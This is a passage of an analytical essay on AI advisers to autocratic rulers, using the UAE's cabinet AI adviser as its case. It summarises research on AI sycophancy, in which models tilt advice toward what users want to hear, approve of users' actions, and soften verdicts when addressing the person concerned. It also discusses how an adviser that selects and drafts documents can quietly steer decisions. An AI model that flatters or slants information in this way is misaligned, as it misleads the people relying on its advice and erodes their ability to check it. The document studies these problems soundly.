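The adviser is meant mainly to improve judgment. Yasser Al Shehhi, another expert quoted by Al Bayan, gave the example of a transport policy that also affects the economy, the environment and infrastructure. Even when nobody is lying, a ministry may miss effects outside its own field, and a system that reads every ministry's papers should be good at finding them.

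The follow-up might also help with incentives, because officials who expect a weekly question have less chance to let an order quietly lapse. Mohammed Al Ketbi, a third expert, expects agents to track progress and identify delays. But an agent's check on whether a job is finished may show only that somebody has marked it as finished. Saddam's mechanics, for example, could have given the expected answer about the seventy vehicles every day.

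A cabinet adviser can also analyse only what comes before the cabinet. Saddam Hussein, Argentina's junta and Putin all kept their invasion plans to a handful of people, so an adviser like the UAE's would have had nothing to analyse. It might have been given China's grain quotas, which were ordinary government business. Such an adviser is therefore better suited to catching slow, routine mistakes than the sudden personal decisions that have caused some of the worst disasters.

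### Watching officials or replacing them

Other autocracies have shown more interest in using AI to replace officials than to advise the ruler. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board in 2025. The vote gives SKAI little power, though it sounds bolder than the UAE's adviser, because one vote seldom decides anything and the state, which owns the fund, can overrule the board. Russia's digital development minister told a forum that AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more".

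In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) explains why this might appeal to a ruler. He summarizes a Foreign Affairs article in which he and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI offers two ways out of the loyalty-competence trade-off. A ruler can watch his subordinates more closely, as China did with Zero Trust, so that able people become less dangerous to him. Or he can give their jobs to machines that nobody can recruit into a plot. Margarita Simonyan, who heads the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news presenters do not exist, and that one advantage is that the police will not search their homes.

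In the UAE, the cabinet's AI adviser follows up on officials' work, and other AI agents will take over some of it. The government presents this as a way to improve efficiency, and there is no evidence that it fears its officials.

Gunitsky and Schneier object that the ruler then depends on a few engineers whose work he cannot judge. In a revolt like Prigozhin's, they could hold back a warning for a few hours. They are also hard to replace. After February 2022 Russia gave technology workers deferments from conscription and subsidized their mortgages, because it could not know in advance which of them it would need. These risks are real, but depending on fewer people can still be safer. Suppose a single traitor is enough to ruin a ruler. With 1,000 officials who each have a 0.1% chance of turning on him, he faces a 63% chance of betrayal. With 50 engineers who are equally likely to turn, the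 chance is about 5%. He would be worse off only if each engineer were more than about twenty times as likely to turn as each official, which is possible if a rival knows whom to bribe.

Most autocracies will also have to rent their best systems from foreign companies. Gunitsky points out that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the UAE's giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi, and Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) reports further agreements in November. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for every customer until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A ruler could lose his AI adviser in the same way. But foreigners make safer guards than ambitious locals, which is why Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor to build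 a foreign battalion in 2011. FedAI uses government infrastructure, which should reduce the risk of a sudden cut-off, at least for models the government can run without their makers.

Replacing officials with AI also works much better for paperwork than for force. An AI agent could process a business licence from start to finish, but it could not arrest anyone. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that monitoring people is not the same as enforcing orders, because a regime still needs people to coerce others, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. The work that is easiest to automate is therefore probably done by officials who never threatened the ruler. He still needs generals and police chiefs, and still has to choose between those who are able and those who are unlikely to threaten him.

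Local officials can also cause trouble by following orders too strictly. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, which Lian wrote with Anastasopoulos, cites China's "zero covid" policy. Officials whom Beijing judged on keeping order enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years. In November 2022 protesters across the country held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words for censors to flag, and on 7 December Beijing announced a sweeping retreat. The article calls such swings from strictness to sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". An adviser might have recommended an earlier and more gradual exit, but economic strain and street protests helped force the sudden one.

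### Who writes the summary

A ruler may lose control without anyone betraying him. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) distinguishes the right to decide from the practical ability to process information. Chinese emperors always had the right to decide, but they could not read every document from a vast empire, so power moved towards the people who prepared them.

Niu takes three mechanisms from Chinese history. In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer, so everyone learned that contradicting him was dangerous. Under the Tang, eunuchs who carried urgent military messages gained the power to send some reports ahead and delay others, and so decide what the emperor treated as urgent. Under the Ming, power came from writing the drafts that the emperor approved. An AI system can combine these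 roles, because it chooses the documents, ranks them and writes the recommendation. It may also tend to agree with the person it advises, as AI models have done in experiments on flattery.

The UAE's adviser will give ministers a final recommendation on every subject, so the Ming case is the closest. Approving a polished draft takes much less work than going back to the original papers. Suppose that a wrong draft costs the country 100, and that a check costs 5 and finds 80% of errors. If *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, checking them is worthwhile when

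*e* × 0.8 × 100 > 5

or when more than 6.25% of drafts are wrong.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Errors in 1,000 drafts | Worth checking? | Errors that get through | Cost of checks and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | Yes | 20 | 7,000 |
| 3% | 30 | No | 30 | 3,000 |

More errors get through with the better adviser because ministers have stopped checking its drafts. If errors are accidental, ministers are right to stop, since the total cost still falls by more than half. But an official who knows that nobody checks can arrange for the adviser to read a misleading cost estimate for his own project, and that error will probably cost far more than 100. Checking a few drafts at random would be a sensible precaution and take little effort.

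Niu proposes slowing decisions down by recording which evidence the system showed and left out, adding a pause before approval, and giving people a procedure for objecting. The UAE could do all of this without weakening its rulers, but it would fit awkwardly with Sheikh Mohammed's wish for faster decisions.

Niu also offers a statistical test, using data from many countries between 2016 and 2024. Countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu considers this consistent with the idea that smoothly run administrations hide their failures. But a capable government might also have fewer failures to record. A country with 50 failures, 40% of them public, has the same 20 records as a country with 100 failures, 20% of them public. The number of records also depends on whether journalists are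 free to report failures. Niu calls the test a "plausibility probe" and accepts that it does not measure how safe AI is in each country. The test doesn't examine advice to rulers at all, so it adds little support to the historical argument.

### An unusually favourable place to try it

The UAE has advantages that most autocracies lack. Abu Dhabi alone is allocating about 13 billion dirhams (3.5 billion dollars) to innovation and AI across its government between 2025 and 2027 (The National, 2025), and it can hire engineers from anywhere. The ruling families share power, though Abu Dhabi's has much more than the others. An able minister from outside these families cannot easily make himself ruler, so the rulers have less reason to prefer mediocre people. A civil servant who reports that a nurseries project is behind schedule also risks far less than one of Saddam's generals did when reporting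 bad news.

If the adviser works in the UAE, that may be because officials there were already fairly competent and willing to give it decent information. Its success would be little evidence of what it could do for a frightened ruler who has driven such people out. A failure under these conditions would be more informative, but the government would have to disclose it.

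## Experiments on whether AI advice is truthful and whether the powerful follow it

Outsiders cannot yet judge the UAE's cabinet adviser, but researchers know more about the advice AI gives ordinary people. An adviser helps a ruler only if it tells him the truth and he acts on it. Recent research has produced much more evidence on the first condition than on the second.

### Why seeing through flattery is not enough

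A sycophantic adviser, human or machine, tells listeners what they want to hear. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin model an AI that knows more than the user about a fact that matters to him. Its objective is both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off, so it slants its message towards what he would like to believe. A naive user takes the message at face value, while a sophisticated user corrects for the slant but still learns less than he would from an honest adviser, because the message changes less when the facts change.

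A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A ruler wants the water behind his dam to stand at 100 metres, and the safe level is 60. The AI reports

(1 − *s*) × safe level + *s* × 100

where *s* is the weight it gives to pleasing him. Advice comes in words, and words are vague, so he misreads any report by about 5 metres. To work back to the safe level he has to divide by 1 − *s*, which also magnifies his misreading.

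| Weight on pleasing him (*s*) | What the AI reports | What a naive ruler believes | Typical error of a ruler who corrects for the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 m | 60 m | 5 m |
| 0.25 | 70 m | 70 m | 6.7 m |
| 0.5 | 80 m | 80 m | 10 m |
| 0.8 | 92 m | 92 m | 25 m |

In Egorov and Sonin's model, better-informed users also get more informative and less biased advice. A ruler who has closed the newspapers and frightened his officials would therefore get worse answers from the same AI than a ruler who had not. More sophisticated users interpret the AI's messages better but can receive worse ones, perhaps because the AI has to flatter a sceptic more to please him as much as a trusting user.

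Their most surprising result is that the tilt does less harm when the user already believes what he wants to believe, and most harm when his beliefs and wishes differ. If a ruler is sure that the rock is sound, a comforting report changes little. The ruler at risk is one who wants the dam but has begun to doubt the rock. Mao was in roughly this position in the winter of 1958–59, when he knew about the Leap's abuses but did not want to give it up.

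The model also suggests a way to test a real AI without knowing the true answer. The tester varies the user's stated goals and stated beliefs separately and sees how the advice changes. A ruler's staff could do this in an afternoon by asking the same question under several invented identities.

### How sycophantic current models are

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several different behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes three common tests. One measures how often a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. Another measures how often a model sides with the stated opinions of users who have described their background and beliefs. The third, called ELEPHANT, scores open-ended advice on how much it overprotects the user's self-image. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), this includes softening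 criticism and accepting the user's description of his situation. Accepting the user's description may be the most dangerous of these habits when the user is a ruler. Argentina's junta needed someone to question its assumption that Britain would not fight. An adviser that accepted the assumption could have planned the Falklands landing very well without warning the junta that Britain might fight.

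Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that, on questions about personal problems, AI models approve of what the user did 49% more often than people do. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared the verdicts that seven models gave in a neutral evaluation with their replies to the person concerned. When replying to that person, all seven changed "at fault" to "not at fault" more often than the reverse. The models can evidently judge more frankly than they do when answering the user, so a ruler might get franker advice by having an aide ask about an unnamed leader in an unnamed country.

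In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether this flattery leads to worse decisions. They recruited 1,510 Americans, who each faced ten of thirty tasks, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or sharing cash with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making a final choice, they either talked to nobody, talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more supportive. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

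| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the points it raised that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between people leaning opposite ways, compared with no chat | −0.22 standard deviations | −0.03 (no clear effect) |

The ordinary chatbot flattered people but still moved them away from their first leanings, closing about a fifth of the gap between the two sides. It also made them slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The chatbot probably had these effects because even a biased list of considerations contains some that the user had missed.

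This is the best evidence that a somewhat sycophantic adviser can still be useful, but the tasks were short and few people's pride depended on them. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm where a person's identity is involved. A ruler may also consult his adviser for years. UNU's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model by Kartik Chandra and colleagues in which a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user into delusion.

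Developers can reduce sycophancy through training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1 (*Enterprise Sycophancy*, 2026). In these tests, one Claude model questioned another over dozens of exchanges, and a separate model graded the result. Anthropic then sampled a million real conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people wanted personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*, from Quantum Zeitgeist, gives the rate as 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. After further training, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions.

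Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no significant trend since 2024. All 54 raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. The two results can both be true. Anthropic, which was evaluating its own product, looked mainly at whether Claude spoke frankly and held its position, while Conlon and Schwardmann counted the arguments in a first reply. A model can hold its position when challenged and still give mostly arguments that favor the user's leaning.

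A model that scores well on a sycophancy test in one setting may score worse in another. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* cites studies in which sycophancy varied with the topic, the user's demographic group and the language, including between Arabic and English. An Emirati minister who consults a model in Arabic therefore can't rely on tests run in English.

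A ruler also would not want an adviser that ignored his opinions completely. If he says that his neighbour's army is weak, he may have seen a secret report. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats sycophancy as part of a useful ability, revising an answer when new information arrives, and warns that suppressing it could make models less responsive to any information. The same paper found that when the prompt also included a reliable source that contradicted the user, models sided with the source more often. Giving the adviser the geologist's survey should therefore help it resist the ruler's optimism.

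### A ruler who can retrain or replace his adviser

An obedient adviser tells the ruler the truth only if he wants it, and a small change to its instructions can make it more agreeable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the instructions for the two chatbots differed by one sentence, which told the more sycophantic one to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning" and in their reasons. That sentence removed most of the chatbot's influence on people's choices. If a ruler complained that his adviser was too negative about national projects, his engineers would know what to change without being ordered to make it lie.

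He could also end up with a flatterer without giving any such instruction. Suppose he consults his adviser once a month. A frank model gives him an unwelcome answer 40% of the time and an agreeable one 10% of the time. After each unwelcome answer, there is a 20% chance that he replaces the model with another, which is equally likely to be frank or agreeable. A frank model then lasts 12.5 months on average and an agreeable one lasts 50, so in the long run he has an agreeable adviser 80% of the time. His replacement decisions produce this result without the fear that a minister would feel.

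The evidence on whether people prefer flatterers is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic AI became more certain they were right and more eager to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, but the differences were tiny. The ordinary chatbot was already agreeable, so people may like flattery only up to a point, though Saddam Hussein seems to have wanted more of it than most people do.

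An AI adviser can accept a ruler's aims and still disagree with him about facts. The political economist Andrew Hall, in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, suggests that an AI advising voters should accept their values as given, check politicians' claims independently, and distinguish disagreements about evidence from disagreements about goals. This approach would suit a ruler's adviser too. If the ruler wanted a dam, the AI would tell him whether the planned structure would stand. But he also controls the AI's instructions, so he can end this arrangement as soon as he dislikes the advice.

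A leader in a democracy could do some of this too. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) expects an AI model to be built around the American president's office and thinks it could reshape official records and the constitutional limits on the president's power.

### What the adviser can read

An honest model can still give bad advice if its sources are one-sided. In the last week before Japan's general election of 8 February 2026, Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which party to support. They posed as 36,300 invented voters who differed in sex, region and views on twelve issues, such as defence spending and nuclear power. All the models could search the web.

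*Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (Stanford FSI, 2026) reports that changing a voter's policy views moved five AI models' party recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing the voter's sex or region moved them by at most 7. Voters would want their views to matter more in this way. But all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, which held about 0.9% of lower-house seats, to left-leaning voters, although other parties had similar positions. Three of the five usually recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party to voters who gave no policy views, so the models did not simply favour the left.

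Miyazaki and Hall think the cause was the Communist Party's newspaper, *Akahata*, which anyone can read free online, whereas Japan's main newspapers block AI companies' web crawlers to protect their copyright. The party's website was among the models' most cited sources, and models asked to classify thirty websites often labelled it as independent journalism. As the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) points out in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, citations are imperfect evidence of what influenced an answer, since a chatbot may have drawn on material other than the source it names. Still, the explanation fits well, and it is hard to see why else five models from three companies would all choose such a small party.

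The Communist Party did not have to trick anybody. In an autocracy the imbalance would be larger, because the state's newspapers are plentiful and free to read, while independent ones are closed or in exile. Training data can carry the same bias, as Waight, Yang and their colleagues found for state-controlled media. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reports on a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The study found that leading chatbots were much more willing to criticise democratic leaders than authoritarian ones. Censorship may be part of the reason, because it leaves models with less published criticism of authoritarian leaders to learn from.

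Biased sources may sway people more than flattery does. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), participants used AI search to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers varied the slant of the search results and how flattering the AI was. The slant strongly affected participants' attitudes, and the flattery had a smaller effect. Most participants probably knew little about the subject, though, and a ruler with firm opinions would be harder to sway with either.

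A ruler could give his AI adviser access to newspapers that he bans for everyone else. But those newspapers have few reporters inside the country, and some articles are never written because people are afraid to write them.

An AI adviser would also need to check what it reads. When Hall asked GPT-5.4 about an American congressional race, it organized the candidates' claims neatly but didn't check them against the candidates' records. An adviser that treated a ministry's claims this way would make a misleading report clearer without correcting it.

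### Whether powerful people take advice

Most of the direct evidence on power and advice is older than modern AI. In 2011 Kelly See and three co-authors reported four studies. In one, professionals who said they had more power took less advice, according to their co-workers. In two experiments, participants who were made to feel powerful grew more confident and gave less weight to advice. In the last experiment, those made to feel powerful also made less accurate final judgments.

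Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick found in 2012 that people who felt powerful discounted advice from experts as much as advice from novices, while others listened more to the experts. The powerful were more confident and saw the adviser as a competitor. When the researchers made powerful people feel they were cooperating with the adviser, they paid more attention to experts again. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 over the data in other papers, though she denies misconduct. The main finding does not depend on her work, because See's team had found it separately.

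A simple formula describes how much people take advice:

final judgment = *w* × own first judgment + (1 − *w*) × advice

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts about a municipal task, saw recommendations from two AI systems, and then revised their forecasts. They gave their own first forecasts about a third of the weight. If a ruler did the same, starting at 100 metres when his adviser recommended 60, he would settle on about 73. If he gave his own opinion 80% of the weight, he would settle on 92, and the dam would be nearly as dangerous as before.

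Expertise does not guarantee that people will use good advice from a machine. In a 2024 trial led by Ethan Goh, 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, then a leading model, had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access may not have known how to use it well, but they must sometimes have had a better answer available and not taken it. But *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) reports that people felt more positive about AI's ethical advice once they saw how good it could be.

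Taking advice does not always help either. In an early field trial, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business mentor on WhatsApp. The mentor made no difference on average over five months. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well gained between 10% and 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those who had been struggling did 8% to 10% worse. Weaker owners may have been worse at choosing which suggestions to follow. Current models give much better advice than GPT-4 did, so fewer of their suggestions should be bad. But if the pattern held for rulers, AI advisers would help good rulers most and might make bad ones govern worse.

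Another danger is trusting AI too much, which worries experienced economic policymakers (Irwin 2026, *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*). *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows mathematically that even accurate advice can lead a rational person to stop looking for more information and so make a worse decision.

For example, a ruler has no idea whether the rock is sound. A mistake either way would cost him 100, and a survey that is right 95% of the time costs 20. Guessing would cost him 50 on average and the survey 25 (its price of 20 plus 5 for the remaining errors), so he orders the survey. Now he gets a free AI adviser that is right 80% of the time. Acting on its advice alone costs him 20 on average, while adding the survey would still cost 25, so he skips the survey. He has saved 5, but his chance of being right has fallen from 95% to 80%. The people in the valley are worse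 off, and he may not count their losses.

### The case for a private adviser

None of these studies tested autocrats. Their subjects were mostly online volunteers, professionals, doctors and small-business owners, and feeling powerful in an experiment is very different from ruling a country for twenty years. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) used a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan to explore how an AI adviser might affect American decisions, but the United States is a democracy.

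Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University who studies how leaders decide to use force, expects AI to make leaders' biases worse. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), she warns of AI "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Conlon and Schwardmann's results partly support her. Their more sycophantic chatbot improved accuracy less than the ordinary one, but made people more certain of their choices. See's team found that powerful people resist advice partly because they are confident, so a flattering AI could make a ruler less willing to listen to anyone else.

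An AI adviser could remove some of the reasons rulers reject advice. A ruler loses face if he gives in to a minister who corrects him in front of the cabinet. An AI can correct him in private and explain the point as often as needed, and he can then announce the new policy as his own idea. Tost and her colleagues found that powerful people listen better to an adviser they don't regard as a rival, and an AI is not competing for the ruler's job. Conlon and Schwardmann showed that people change their minds after talking to a chatbot that mostly agrees with them, and some rulers may accept little more disagreement than that.

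This case is strongest for a ruler who is open to persuasion but afraid of looking weak. It is much weaker for one like Stalin, who suspected his sources, or Erdoğan, who had his own theory. Privacy also makes advice easier to ignore, because people who don't know what the adviser recommended can't ask the ruler why he did the opposite. Bryson thinks that the more powerful a leader is, the more he needs a network of people who can hold him to account, and a private conversation with a machine leaves those people out.
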